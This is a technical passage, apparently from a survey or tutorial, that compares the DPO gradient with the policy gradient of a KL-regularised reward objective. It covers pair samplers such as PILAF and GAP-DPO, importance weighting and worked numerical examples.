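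| True gap | Implicit gap | Coefficient for J | Coefficient for DPO | DPO divided by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.122 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.453 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

When the implicit gap is zero, the DPO coefficient cannot exceed 0.5, so a pair with a true gap of 10 gets barely more weight than one with a gap of 3. The last row has the same remaining gap as the second, but DPO gives it about 55 times less weight, whereas J weights a missing unit of reward equally in both rows. The DPO weight in the last row is small because the policy already predicts that 99.3 per cent of judges will choose the better response, close to the true figure of 99.8 per cent.

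Whether this compression is a fault depends on how much one trusts large rewards. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) treats it as useful. The method trains a policy with PPO to maximise its probability of beating a known good answer. Because that probability saturates, further improvement on prompts where the policy already wins comfortably adds little to the objective, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation of those prompts. If the reward is a noisy estimate, capping the influence of extreme values is sensible for the same reason that a median is sometimes a better summary than a mean.

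Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, using problems where the reward is exact. Their models choose which customers to visit or which items to pack, and the value of any solution is easy to calculate. They use no reference model, but they add a bonus for entropy, which favours spread-out probabilities and is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. In their illustration, the implicit reward is therefore 0.05 times the log-probability. They compare two pairs of solutions. In the first pair, the better solution is worth 10 more and is about as probable as the other. In the second, the better solution is worth only 0.01 more, and its log-probability is 50 lower.

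Zhang and colleagues always label the higher-value solution as preferred, without the errors that Bradley-Terry judges would make. The coefficient for a pair then depends only on how wrong the policy's prediction is, and the nearly worthless comparison gets the larger coefficient. The table also shows the coefficients that the formulas above would give.

| Coefficient on the pair | Reward gap of 10 | Reward gap of 0.01 |
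|---|---|---|
| Preference loss, better solution always labelled as preferred | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Preference loss, Bradley-Terry labels | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Gradient of J | 10.0 | 2.51 |
| Gradient of expected reward | 10 | 0.01 |

Part of the effect comes from the error-free labels, and the effect shrinks when near-ties produce near-random votes. J also gives substantial weight to the near-tie, because a log-probability difference of 50 between two almost equal solutions is a large and unrewarded departure from uniform. Bradley-Terry labels underweight the valuable pair relative to the near-tie by a factor of about 3.4 compared with J, and by a factor in the hundreds compared with expected reward. The example is a fair criticism of preference losses, but how serious it is depends on which objective they are supposed to serve.

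For pairs sampled from the current policy, Zhang and colleagues also bound the distance between the policy gradient and a preference gradient by a constant times the average mismatch in coefficients. They weight each pair's loss by its reward gap to reduce that mismatch. The bound depends on the gradients' lengths as well as their directions, so it can be large even when the two gradients are parallel. They say that the bound does not establish convergence or a higher expected return.

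### Which pairs enter the average

The gradient of J averages over pairs of responses drawn independently from the current policy, so each pair is weighted by the product of its two responses' probabilities. DPO averages over the pairs the developers collected, and the loss does not correct for how often the policy would have sampled them.

The earlier example in which a correct label lowered expected reward shows how much this can matter. The policy and the reference both gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the true rewards were 2, 1 and 0, and β was 1. With one logit (an adjustable score) for each response, the gradient of J is (0.275, −0.203, −0.073). The table gives the average DPO direction for different sources of pairs, all with Bradley-Terry labels. The cosine measures how closely each direction matches the gradient of J, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the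 opposite direction.

| Source of the pairs | A | B | C | Cosine with the gradient of J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two draws from the policy | 0.123 | −0.094 | −0.029 | 0.9997 |
| Each of the three pairs equally often | 0.204 | 0 | −0.204 | 0.70 |
| Only B with C | 0 | 0.231 | −0.231 | −0.26 |

With on-policy pairs, DPO and the policy gradient agree almost perfectly here. B loses probability because it is usually paired with A, which the judges prefer. In the last row, B is paired only with C, so B's probability rises and A's falls. The judges, policy and loss are the same in every row.

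A policy gradient can also use old pairs, but it has to reweight them. Wu and colleagues multiply each pair's term by the ratio of the current to the old probability of $y_1$, and by the same ratio for $y_2$. If both responses have become twice as probable since sampling, the pair counts four times as much. These ratios become very noisy when responses are long and the policy has changed a lot since sampling, so Wu and colleagues clip the updates to limit the effect of the noise. DPO avoids this noise because it omits the ratios, but its gradient therefore remains an average over the old pairs.

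When the pairs are sampled afresh from the current policy, the two gradients differ only in how they weight each pair. In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared their pairwise policy gradient method, P3O, with an online version of DPO in which a reward model labelled the pairs. They trained a summarisation model with 6 billion parameters and question-answering models with 1 and 6 billion. In summarisation, DPO improved faster, but its KL divergence was 25 per cent higher than P3O's at the same reward. In question answering, DPO's answers beat P3O's in 49.5 per cent of comparisons judged by the reward model, but in only 45.4 per cent of those judged by GPT-4.

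Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO moves towards the optimal policy by a different measure of distance, so its intermediate steps need not improve the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The formulas are consistent with this, but the experiment cannot confirm it because P3O also clips its updates and DPO does not. They also say that policy gradients guarantee improvement at every update, which is true for a small enough step along the exact gradient but not for a step along a gradient estimated from a few samples.

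### The first step when reward gaps are small

At the reference policy the implicit gap is zero for every pair, and the DPO coefficient is $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Near zero the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope 1/4, so this is approximately $\Delta^*/4$. If the pairs are on-policy, then

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{1}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\Delta^*\,(\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta r_\theta(y_2))\big] = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta J.$$

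The two gradients approximately match, up to a factor of β/2. This factor changes only the length of the step, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. Since J and expected reward have the same gradient at this point, a small enough DPO step also raises expected reward.

The approximation gradually worsens as the gap grows, with the true coefficient falling short of $\Delta^*/4$ by 8 per cent at a gap of 1, 24 per cent at 2 and 40 per cent at 3. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73 per cent agreement among judges, so the approximation is good when most pairs are hard to judge.

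β has no effect on the direction of this first step. It multiplies every term equally, and what counts as a small gap depends on the true reward alone. After the first step the implicit gaps are no longer zero, but the same factor of β/2 applies with on-policy pairs for as long as both gaps stay small. Feng and colleagues say that sampling uniformly from the current policy leaves the gradients misaligned, which is correct in general, and they design a sampling scheme to offset the changing slope of the logistic function.

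### The first step when reward gaps are large

Reversing the step that turned single responses into pairs gives the DPO direction another form. Still at the reference policy with on-policy pairs, it is exactly

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = 2\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[W(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad W(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(y'))\big].$$

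W(y) is the probability that a judge prefers y to a fresh response from the current policy. The first DPO step is therefore a policy-gradient step with W in place of the reward, and it raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. When all reward gaps are small, W is a linear function of the reward, so the substitution makes no difference. When some gaps are large, a response can win most of its comparisons and still earn less than the average reward.

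*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for any pair distribution and any stage of training. It shows that a DPO step raises a response when its true probability of beating the rivals in its pairs exceeds the probability predicted by the policy's implicit rewards. At the reference policy, the predicted probability is one half.

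Their proof treats each response as if it had its own parameter, and the theorem includes the claim that the probability of a response outside the data does not change. This cannot hold in general because probabilities sum to one, and in the earlier example A lost probability after a comparison between B and C. The theorem is safer when read as a statement about each response's score before normalisation. For a language model, the difference may often be small. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the probabilities of other responses hardly changed, except that a response similar in meaning to the preferred one became more probable.

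In the next example, response A is rare and excellent. The policy and the reference both give responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. The true rewards are 10, 1 and 0, β = 1, and each response has its own logit.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Win rate against the policy | Gradient of J | DPO direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 0.950 | 0.855 | 0.090 |
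| B | 0.45 | 1 | 0.554 | −0.203 | 0.049 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | 0.346 | −0.653 | −0.139 |

B's reward of 1 is below the policy's expected reward of 1.45, so the policy gradient lowers B's logit. But DPO raises it, because B wins 55 per cent of its comparisons. The contributions of the separate pairs, shown in the table below, explain the difference. Each contribution is added to the logit of the better response and subtracted from that of the worse one.

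| Pair | Share of sampled pairs | Reward gap | Contribution to the gradient of J | Contribution to the DPO direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9% | 9 | 0.405 | 0.045 |
| A and C | 9% | 10 | 0.450 | 0.045 |
| B and C | 40.5% | 1 | 0.203 | 0.094 |

The other 41.5 per cent of pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing. In the gradient of J, B's heavy loss to A outweighs its more frequent but narrow wins over C. In the DPO gradient, a loss to A counts only about twice as much as a win over C, and the wins are 4.5 times as common, so they outweigh the losses.

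With the probabilities fixed, whether the methods disagree depends on A's reward. If it were below 5.5, B's reward would be above average and both methods would raise B. Above 5.5, the policy gradient lowers B, but DPO still raises it even if A's reward is 1000, because a lost comparison can never have a coefficient below −0.5. If all three rewards are divided by ten, the methods agree again. The DPO direction is then (0.040, −0.009, −0.031), and its cosine with the gradient of J is 0.9999.

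Rewards as extreme as A's are hard to learn from comparisons. At a gap of 9, a Bradley-Terry judge would prefer B to A about once in 8,100 comparisons. Distinguishing a gap of 9 from a gap of 6 would take thousands of labels on that pair, unless the data also contained responses of intermediate quality to link the two. A reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same problem, so RLHF would not automatically recover the policy gradient in the table. The disagreement matters more in practice when a program can calculate the reward directly, as in the problems that Zhang and colleagues study.

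The DPO step raises expected reward overall in this example, because the gains from raising A and lowering C outweigh the loss from raising B. Its cosine with the gradient of J is 0.84, so a short step increases expected reward by 84 per cent as much as a step of the same length along that gradient.

That compensation depends on the model being free to move all three logits. If the model's parameters allow only B's logit to change, the DPO direction is 0.049 and the gradient of J is −0.203, so they point in opposite directions. Raising B's logit by 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.095, 0.475 and 0.430, and expected reward falls from 1.45 to 1.43. This happens even though the labels follow the true reward, both responses in every pair come from the current policy, and the KL penalty has no gradient at this point.

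## Sampling pairs so that the gradients match

When both responses in each pair come from the current policy, the DPO direction and the gradient of J differ only in how they weight each pair. DPO gives too little weight to pairs with large gaps. A trainer can compensate by drawing such pairs more often, because a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much in the average. Feng and colleagues use this idea in PILAF (Policy-Interpolated Learning for Aligned Feedback).

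### The pair distribution for an exact match

On-policy sampling produces the pair $(y_1, y_2)$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)$. The DPO coefficient on the pair is $\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)$, and the coefficient in the gradient of J is $\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta$. For a single prompt, the gradients therefore match exactly if the pairs follow

$$\mu(y_1, y_2) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)\;\frac{\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta}{\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)}.$$

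The fraction is always positive, so the formula defines a proper distribution. As the two gaps approach each other, the fraction approaches $1/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$, where $\sigma'(z) = \sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$ is the slope of the logistic function. With more than one prompt, the constant of proportionality differs between them, so the loss has to weight the prompts to correct for this.

The earlier example with a rare, excellent response shows how far this distribution can be from on-policy sampling. Responses A, B and C had probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 and rewards of 10, 1 and 0, and the policy still equalled the reference. Excluding pairs of identical responses, on-policy sampling puts A in 31 per cent of pairs. Matching the gradients exactly requires A in 66 per cent. At that rate, B loses to A often enough for its logit to fall, as it does under the policy gradient.

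Trainers don't know the true gap $\Delta^*$ in the formula, which is why they collect labels, but they could estimate it from earlier labels. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) does something similar to choose which pairs to label. It trains small auxiliary models on the labels so far to predict the judge's preference, and favours pairs on which this prediction disagrees with the policy's. Matching the gradients exactly would also require the size of the gap, which is hard to estimate from labels when the gap is large.

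Changing the pair distribution is also safe only under the Bradley-Terry model. For a finite set of responses, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the same for every sampler that can produce all the responses if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Otherwise, a new sampler can change which policy minimises the loss, as well as the path training takes towards it.

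### Using the implicit gap in place of the true gap

Feng and colleagues replace the exact fraction with $1/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$, which contains only the implicit gap. The trainer can calculate this from the probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference. The replacement relies on a first-order approximation:

$$\frac{\sigma(\Delta^*) - \sigma(\Delta_\theta)}{\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)} \approx \Delta^* - \Delta_\theta.$$

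It is accurate when the implicit gap is already close to the true one. To sample with these weights, they use the identity $1/\sigma'(z) = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$. The constant term corresponds to ordinary on-policy pairs. The exponential terms correspond to pairs from two altered versions of the policy, one optimistic and one pessimistic about its own implicit reward:

$$\pi^+(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{r_\theta(y)}}{Z^+}, \qquad \pi^-(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-r_\theta(y)}}{Z^-}.$$

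$Z^+$ and $Z^-$ are normalising constants. Since $r_\theta = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the optimistic version is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and exaggerates the changes made by training so far. The pessimistic version is proportional to $\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$ and partly undoes those changes.

The theoretical scheme, T-PILAF, has three steps for each prompt:

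1. With probability $Z^+Z^-/(1 + Z^+Z^-)$, draw one response from $\pi^+$ and the other from $\pi^-$. Otherwise, draw both from $\pi_\theta$.
2. Ask the judge which response is better.
3. Multiply the DPO loss on the pair by a prompt weight proportional to $1 + Z^+Z^-$.

The first step produces the ordered pair with probability $\pi_\theta(y_1)\pi_\theta(y_2)(1 + e^{\Delta_\theta})/(1 + Z^+Z^-)$. Averaging over the two orders replaces the factor $1 + e^{\Delta_\theta}$ with $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 + e^{\Delta_\theta} + e^{-\Delta_\theta})$, which equals $1/(2\sigma'(\Delta_\theta))$. The prompt weight cancels the denominator $1 + Z^+Z^-$.

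For example, let β = 1 and let the true rewards of A, B and C be 5, 1 and 0. Partway through training, the policy gives each response a probability of one third, while the reference gives A only 0.009 and splits the rest equally between B and C. The implicit reward gap is therefore 4 between A and either of the others, and 0 between B and C. The implicit gaps of A and B over C are each 1 smaller than the true gaps, so the gradient of J raises the logits of A and B equally.

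| Source of the pairs | Rise in B's logit for each unit rise in A's | Cosine with the gradient of J |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 20 | 0.89 |
| T-PILAF | 1.4 | 0.99 |

With on-policy pairs, DPO has almost no effect on A because the policy already predicts that 98 per cent of judges will prefer A to C, close to the true figure of 99 per cent. T-PILAF compares A with C about 14 times as often as B with C, which makes up for most of the difference.

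### The size of the error

The main theorem in Feng and colleagues' paper states that, with T-PILAF sampling,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{\bar{Z}}\,\nabla_\theta J + T_2, \qquad \|T_2\| \le \frac{0.1\,(1 + e^{2R})\,G}{\bar{Z}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta^* - \Delta_\theta)^2\big].$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the average of $1 + Z^+Z^-$ over prompts, $R$ bounds the absolute values of both the true and the implicit rewards, and $G$ bounds the gradient norm of any implicit reward. If the error term $T_2$ is small, a DPO step is approximately a gradient step on $J$.

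The factor $0.1(1 + e^{2R})$ is 5.6 when R = 2 and about 2,200 when R = 5. If the true and implicit gaps differ by the same amount, d, on every pair, the term containing $\nabla J$ has length at most $Gd/\bar{Z}$. The error bound exceeds this when d is above 0.18 for R = 2, or 0.00045 for R = 5. The theorem then cannot guarantee even that the DPO step raises J.

The bound is often far too pessimistic. The example above has R = 5 and differences of up to 1, yet the cosine is 0.99. But the exponential reflects a real weakness that appears when the policy is confident and wrong. The next table compares the exact weight for a pair with the T-PILAF weight. Its last two columns give the coefficient under T-PILAF weighting and the one that J requires.

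| True gap | Implicit gap | Exact weight | T-PILAF weight | DPO coefficient after T-PILAF weighting | Coefficient for J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.3 | 4 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 6 | 5 | 237 | 150 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 150 | −74 | −5 |

The scheme works well for the pair in the third row, which plain DPO underweights by a factor of about 55 relative to the first row. In the last row, the policy implies a 99 per cent win rate for one response, though the two are equally good. The scheme draws such pairs very often because their implicit gap is large, and the DPO coefficient on each is also large. The correction has the right sign but is about 15 times too strong.

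At the reference policy (second row), every implicit reward is zero, so $\pi^+$, $\pi^-$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the same distribution and T-PILAF is ordinary on-policy sampling. It therefore can't correct the underweighting of large true gaps on the first step, which still raises B in the example with the rare, excellent response. T-PILAF can help only after training has moved the implicit gaps away from zero.

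### A second argument, from noisy labels

Feng and colleagues also give a statistical reason for their sampler. The information in a pair's label is proportional to $\sigma'(\Delta^*)$, which is largest when the judge is equally likely to choose either response. It also increases with the difference between the two rewards' gradients with respect to the model's parameters. The most informative pairs to label are therefore near-ties between responses whose reward gradients differ greatly.

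T-PILAF favours pairs with large implicit gaps, whose labels are usually predictable and so carry less information. Near the optimum, the weight $1/\sigma'(\Delta_\theta)$ cancels the loss of information from $\sigma'(\Delta^*)$. Together, the labels then determine the parameters most precisely in the directions where J is most sensitive to them. Feng and colleagues prove that with n labels and d parameters, the shortfall in J shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n.

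This result assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the true reward, that training already ends close to it, and that there are very many labels. A language model usually has far more parameters than its dataset has labels, so the result is better evidence for the choice of weights than for the accuracy of any particular run.

### The version for language models

The trainer can't compute $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ because each is a sum over all possible responses. It is also hard to sample whole responses from $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$, since a language model generates one token at a time. The practical algorithm, PILAF, makes these simplifications:

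- A fair coin flip decides between an on-policy pair and an optimistic-pessimistic pair.
- Every prompt has the same weight in the loss.
- The altered policies work token by token. At each position, the sampler adds the logits of the two models, using $(1+\beta)h_\theta - \beta h_{\text{ref}}$ for the optimistic version and $(1-\beta)h_\theta + \beta h_{\text{ref}}$ for the pessimistic one.

Feng and colleagues count one model's pass over one response as one forward pass. An on-policy pair takes two forward passes, and an optimistic-pessimistic pair takes four because both models must run for each response. The average across both kinds of pair is three, compared with two for on-policy sampling alone. The labelling cost doesn't change.

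The coin flip can lose much of the benefit. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, $Z^+Z^-$ is at least 1, so T-PILAF draws optimistic-pessimistic pairs at least half the time. In the three-response example with β = 1, it draws them 93 per cent of the time. A fair coin there gives a cosine of 0.92, closer to the 0.89 of on-policy sampling than to the 0.99 of T-PILAF.

Feng and colleagues justify setting both sums to 1 by arguing that $e^{r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 when β is small. Their own results cast doubt on this, because the average implicit reward of the policy's responses equals β times the policy's KL divergence. In one experiment below, β was 0.1 and the final KL divergence was 25, so the average implicit reward was 2.5 and $Z^+$ was typically at least 12. The coin flip could still be nearly right, because it requires only the product $Z^+Z^-$ to be near 1. That happens when the implicit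 reward varies little between the policy's responses to the same prompt.

### Experiments with PILAF

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of requests chosen to test helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned the base model on the dataset's preferred responses and used the result as the reference policy. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, replaced human judges. It labelled pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model and supplied the reward in the final evaluation. They set β to 0.1 throughout.

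The experiments compared PILAF with three other samplers. On-policy sampling drew both responses from the current policy. A hybrid method drew one from the policy and one from the reference model, and used a modified loss. Best-and-worst-of-8 drew eight responses from the policy and sent the judge the ones with the highest and lowest implicit reward.

The PILAF experiments used both online DPO and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the trainer samples and labels a whole dataset, trains on it, and then repeats. PILAF is identical to on-policy sampling in the first round, so all the samplers in the iterative runs started from the same model, which had completed one round of on-policy training.

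| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | J | Online: reward | KL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-and-worst-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

(The J of −8.96 for the hybrid method is probably a slip, since its reward and KL divergence give −8.07.)

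PILAF had the highest J in both settings. In the iterative runs, it reached the other samplers' final rewards with about 40 per cent less training. Most of its advantage over on-policy sampling came from staying closer to the reference policy. Reward accounts for 0.08 of the 0.69 difference in J in the online runs, and for 0.36 of the 1.38 difference in the iterative runs.

Feng and colleagues also started online DPO from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. PILAF ended with a J of −6.19, against −7.93 for on-policy sampling. This was the largest difference of the three experiments, which fits the theory, because an overfitted policy is likely to have large implicit gaps.

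None of this shows that the gradients agreed better, since Feng and colleagues did not measure the angle between the DPO direction and the gradient of J. PILAF could have kept the KL divergence down simply because a quarter of its responses come from a version of the policy that leans towards the reference. The hybrid method, which takes half its responses from the reference, also had a lower KL divergence than on-policy sampling. In the iterative runs, the theorem applies only to the first step of each round, because the policy then moves away from the one that produced the pairs. The results also lack error bars, and the judge was built to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which human judges may not follow.

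### Samplers chosen for fast convergence

The same weights are useful for a different goal. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, study how quickly DPO moves the implicit gaps towards the true ones. They consider a small set of responses, each with its own logit and a true reward between 0 and 1, and assume the trainer has access to the exact average gradient. Training starts at the reference policy and uses one particular learning rate.

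They compare three samplers. The first draws both responses uniformly from the whole set. The second mixes uniform pairs with optimistic-pessimistic pairs based on the true reward, so it is useful only as a benchmark. The third replaces the true reward with the implicit reward, as PILAF does, which makes it practical. For each sampler, the table gives an upper bound on the difference between the true and implicit reward gaps of any pair after T updates.

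| Sampler | Limit after T updates | Limit after 5 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.588^{T}$ | 0.07 |
| Mixed, using the true reward | $0.5^{\,2^T - 1}$ | 0.0000000005 |
| Mixed, using the implicit reward | $0.611^{\,2^T - 1}$ | 0.0000002 |

With the mixed samplers, the weight on each pair cancels the slope of the logistic function. With the right learning rate, one update removes the first-order error and leaves only an error proportional to the square of the previous one, similar to Newton's method. Shi and colleagues give a three-response case in which uniform sampling cannot converge this fast for any learning rate in a wide range.

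A method can converge quickly even if its steps don't match the gradient of J. Shi and colleagues start from uniform pairs, whereas the gradient of J weights pairs by the policy's probabilities. In the first three-response example, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first step from uniform pairs had a cosine of only 0.70 with the gradient of J. Yet one update at their learning rate raises J from 1.450 to 1.599, just below the maximum of 1.603. Their proof doesn't cover rewards as high as 2, but the example shows that a large step in a poorly matched direction can still land near the optimum. This works because every response has its own logit and the sampler visits every pair, and neither condition holds for a language model.

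When the gradient is noisy, their guarantee for the practical sampler requires one more safeguard. The sampler discards some optimistic-pessimistic pairs whose implicit gap exceeds 1, which in effect caps a pair's total weight at 5.1. For the confident and wrong policy described above, with a true gap of 0 and an implicit gap of 5, the cap changes the coefficient from −74 to −2.5, while J requires −5. The cap also reduces the weight on pairs like the one with gaps of 6 and 5, where the large weight was helpful.

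For language models, Shi and colleagues replace the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. They show that the shortfall in J is at most the average error in the gap between a response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy, so errors on responses that neither policy produces hardly matter. Their altered policies mix the two models' logits with a weight of one half, which at β = 0.1 is five times the weight in PILAF. They set the share of optimistic-pessimistic pairs to 0.7 in one experiment and 1 in the other, although their formula gives about 0.96 and 0.61 respectively.

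They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Safe-RLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a set of general prompts. Each run had three rounds, and the same reward model labelled the pairs and evaluated the results. The table gives win rates against the reference policy on test prompts, with the standard deviation over three random seeds.

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | General prompts |
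|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3 ± 0.5% | 79.0 ± 0.9% |
| Current policy | 78.3 ± 0.2% | 83.5 ± 0.9% |
| One from each | 78.7 ± 0.2% | 82.1 ± 1.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler | 80.7 ± 0.8% | 84.4 ± 1.7% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise improvements of 7.4 and 5.4 percentage points over pairs from the reference policy. Most of that improvement comes from using the current policy instead. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 on the general prompts, but the 0.9-point gain is well within the variation between seeds.

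### Choosing the best and worst of several responses

A simpler way to find pairs with large gaps is to sample several responses, score them and keep the best and the worst. When the score is the true reward, this changes the first DPO step, which PILAF cannot do. In the example with the rare, excellent response, keeping the best and worst of 8 responses puts A in 57 per cent of the pairs and raises the cosine between the first step and the gradient of J from 0.84 to 0.89.

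B's logit still rises, however. A set of eight responses that includes A nearly always includes C as well, so the loser is C rather than B. B loses to A in fewer than 1 per cent of pairs and beats C in 43 per cent. For the gradients to match exactly, 31 per cent of pairs would have to compare A with B. Keeping only the best and worst responses gives large gaps more weight, but it discards the comparisons that show a middling response to be worse than average.

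The choice of score also matters. Feng and colleagues show the judge only two responses at a time, so their version of the method selects pairs by implicit reward. At the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero, so this is no better than picking two of the eight responses at random.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, derive a selection rule from the gradients. They want a model to write as a particular user would, and they assume that the utility $q(y)$ of every response is known. They maximise expected utility, with no KL term. For a candidate pair, they take the inner product of the DPO step and an estimate of the utility gradient. This inner product approximates how much the step would raise expected utility.

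Computing this for every pair would be too expensive, so they assume that the log-probability gradients of two different responses are nearly perpendicular and about equally long. If the policy has not moved far from the one that generated the candidates, the estimated gain is then proportional to

$$\sigma(-\hat{z})\,\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the implicit reward gap under the current policy or a recent one. Their method, GAP-DPO, picks the pair with the highest value from ten candidates for each prompt. At the reference policy $\hat{z}$ is zero, so the rule selects the responses with the highest and lowest utility.

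GAP-DPO and PILAF treat confident predictions in opposite ways. When the policy already ranks a pair correctly with an implicit gap of 5, the pair's DPO coefficient is small. PILAF is meant to correct the average gradient direction, so it gives the pair extra weight to make up for the small coefficient. GAP-DPO avoids the pair because it is meant to find the single pair with the largest immediate gain, and a small coefficient means little gain from the step.

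To estimate that gain, Jin and colleagues estimate the utility gradient from the same two responses in the pair, so under their simplified rule any correctly ordered pair appears to help. The rule would give a positive score even to the comparison of B with C that lowered expected reward in the first three-response example. Their full formula would do the same without the assumption about perpendicular gradients. In practice the rule would seldom choose that pair, because ten candidates would almost always include A, and A and C have a larger utility gap.

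Jin and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA2-7B. Their utility was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the user's own text. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores on test data for DPO with pairs from different sources.

| How the pairs were chosen | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own text against a sampled response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
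| Highest and lowest implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Highest and lowest utility | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| GAP-DPO's full rule | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Choosing the best and worst responses by utility helped on all four tasks and accounted for almost all the improvement. The factor $\sigma(-\hat{z})$ added little except on headlines. The utility was also the test metric, which favours the two utility-based methods. On METEOR, a different measure of overlap, they scored lower on book reviews (0.30) than the first method in the table (0.31).

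As with PILAF, the main results for GAP-DPO do not include the angle between the DPO step and the gradient it is supposed to follow. They also do not include a comparison with a policy gradient, which would be a natural alternative because GAP-DPO needs a utility score for every candidate, and a trainer who can score any response can estimate the gradient of expected utility directly.

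## Using pairs from other models or earlier checkpoints

Samplers such as PILAF work only if the trainer can draw and label new pairs during training. Many developers instead use a fixed dataset. Public datasets contain responses from other models, and pairs the model produced itself go out of date as training changes it. DPO then averages over pairs the current policy might rarely produce, yet models trained this way often improve.

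### Correcting the mismatch with weights

Let μ be the distribution of the pairs in the dataset. To recover the average over on-policy pairs, a trainer can multiply each pair's contribution to the DPO direction by

$$w(y_1, y_2) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_2)}{\mu(y_1, y_2)}.$$

This ratio is an importance weight. Wu and colleagues apply the same correction to old pairs in their pairwise policy gradient. After the correction, DPO's gradient differs from the gradient of J only in how the logistic function weights the gaps.

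The weights average 1, but they vary enormously for long responses. If an earlier checkpoint generated both responses, w is a product with one factor for each token in the two responses. Suppose the checkpoint chose between two equally likely tokens at each position, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Each token then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. The table shows the result for 100,000 pairs. The effective number of pairs is the actual number divided by the average squared weight, which is roughly how many on-policy pairs would give an equally precise average.

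| Tokens in each response | Average squared weight | Effective number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 67,000 |
| 500 | 21,000 | 5 |

With 500 tokens, a typical pair has a weight of about 0.007, and a few pairs with huge weights determine the direction of the step.

PPO avoids the long product by weighting each token by its own ratio alone. This corrects for the choice of that token but not for the change in probability of the text before it. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that per-token ratios are more stable than ratios for whole responses. But the proof that justifies these ratios in PPO needs a separate estimate of each token's contribution to the reward, whereas GRPO assigns one value to the whole response. They therefore ran GRPO only on fresh samples.

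When the pairs come from other models, the trainer often can't calculate μ at all.

### Responses outside the data

No weight can restore a response that the dataset doesn't contain. DPO never compares such a response with anything, so its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other responses. After a small step of size η on one pair, the log-probability of an uncompared response z changes by approximately

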